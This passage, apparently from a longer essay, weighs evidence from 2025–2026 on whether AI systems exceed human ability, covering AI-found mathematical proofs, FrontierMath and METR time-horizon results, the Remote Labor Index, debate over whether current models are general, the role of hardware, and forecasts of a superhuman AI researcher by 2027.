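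One of Claude's suggestions was a chain of constructions called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, the chain would have √*X* steps, or 1,000 steps for the first million numbers. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a machine can do together. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof is better evidence of what a machine can find on its own, though people still chose the problem and built the system.

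Companies choose which results to announce, so these successes could give too favourable an impression. Aaronson assumed that OpenAI had tried to prove his conjecture and was surprised that the October release did not include it. Selective announcement is a weaker explanation for the Riemann hypothesis result. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that people had named that problem in advance, more often than any other, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

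Results on fixed tests are consistent with this. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent for the model of the same name. A Chinese news report by henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, says that this model also solved the last problem that no AI had managed. Someone already knew the answer to every problem in the test, so a perfect score shows only that a machine has caught up with the people who set them, whereas solving open problems can show that it has gone further.

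### Where machines are still weaker than people

Software is another field with many checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure models' time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who took the same tests.

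A model can have a long time horizon without having superhuman ability, since people can also finish the tasks and the model fails half of them. The testers were skilled, but not necessarily the best in the world. These results are therefore weaker evidence of superiority than the mathematical proofs, although when a model completes a 27-hour task correctly, it may well be much faster than a person.

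METR also tested models on tasks that depend on judgement, and they did much worse. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Part of this gap may exist because reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer at once, but is harder to apply when nobody can define success clearly or when success takes years to confirm.

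The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers a wider range of work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, the highest score so far, and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The top score rose 16-fold in just over a year, but the best agent does worse than an ordinary professional on nearly three projects in five.

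The table puts these results side by side.

| Kind of work | Result in late 2026 | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Proving open conjectures | Riemann, Unique Games, Aaronson-Ambainis and others | Beyond what the best specialists had managed |
| Research-level problems with known answers | 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very few individuals, if any, could match it |
| Software tasks with checkable answers | Half of tasks that take a person up to 27 hours | Usually equal to or better than skilled testers |
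| Operating a computer | 72.6% on a test called OSWorld 2.0 | Still fails more than a quarter of tasks |
| Paid freelance projects | 41.3% at least as good as a professional's | Worse on most projects |
| Designing tests of AI | None useful to METR's staff | Worse than experts |

No single model holds all these records. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares models on an index that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

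Machines running on ordinary chips, with training quite unlike a human upbringing, have therefore already surpassed the best people in parts of mathematics. This shows that a machine that learns from people can exceed human level in at least some fields. But "far above human level" means a wide margin across nearly all intellectual tasks, and the best agent still does worse than ordinary professionals on the freelance projects.

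### Whether these systems are general

Besides producing the mathematical results, language models write software, hold conversations and do some freelance work well. A defender of the ceiling therefore couldn't fairly call their skill narrow, like a chess program's, though that description did fit AlphaGo Zero. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises a commentary in Nature by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that current AI is already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They say that learning less efficiently than a child doesn't count against this, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one.

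The philosopher Tim Maudlin, replying on the same page, objects that good answers do not prove intelligence. In principle, an enormous look-up table could give a suitable reply to anything anyone typed, and no one would call it intelligent. He thinks we may consider the fact that computers did not grow up or go to school.

Maudlin's example shows that we cannot tell from a system's behaviour what is going on inside it. The example is less of a problem for claims about ability. Somebody would have to fill in the table of answers first, and before 2026 nobody could have written the entry for the Riemann hypothesis, so whatever produced that proof was not a store of human answers.

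### How much credit belongs to the chips

AlphaGo Zero and the network that learned from human experts had the same design and ran on the same kind of hardware, so AlphaGo Zero won because of what it learned from, not because of its chips.

A newer example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a model works out unfamiliar puzzles. According to EconoTimes (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software that connected it to the test. A score therefore measures a whole system, including parts that have nothing to do with its substrate.

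Hardware still made the winning methods practical. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days. At an hour a game, a person who never slept would need about 560 years to play that many. People can also learn from checkable answers, as mathematics students do when they test their own proofs, but they get far fewer attempts. The results therefore show that digital chips are good enough for superhuman mathematics when engineers use the right methods, but not that chips are necessary for it.

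### A forecast for 2027

Some forecasters expect machines to overcome their remaining weaknesses very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term for roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would come close to the definition of far above human level, depending on how wide its margin was.

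A few months earlier, even the member of the group with the shortest forecast gave only a 50 per cent chance that such a researcher would arrive before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which agrees with

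2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.7.

METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. The same calculation converts that range to a factor between 1.2 and 2.4, which could mean anything from a useful boost to a dramatic change. Outsiders can do little to narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

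Recent forecasts about AI have tended to be too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, a public forecasting site still put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at about 2035 just before the announcement, and in July had put it in the 2040s. But the Riemann hypothesis was a problem with a checkable answer. An AI researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking and how to test a new system. The tests that models designed for METR suggest that they were still poor at this part of the job in November 2026.
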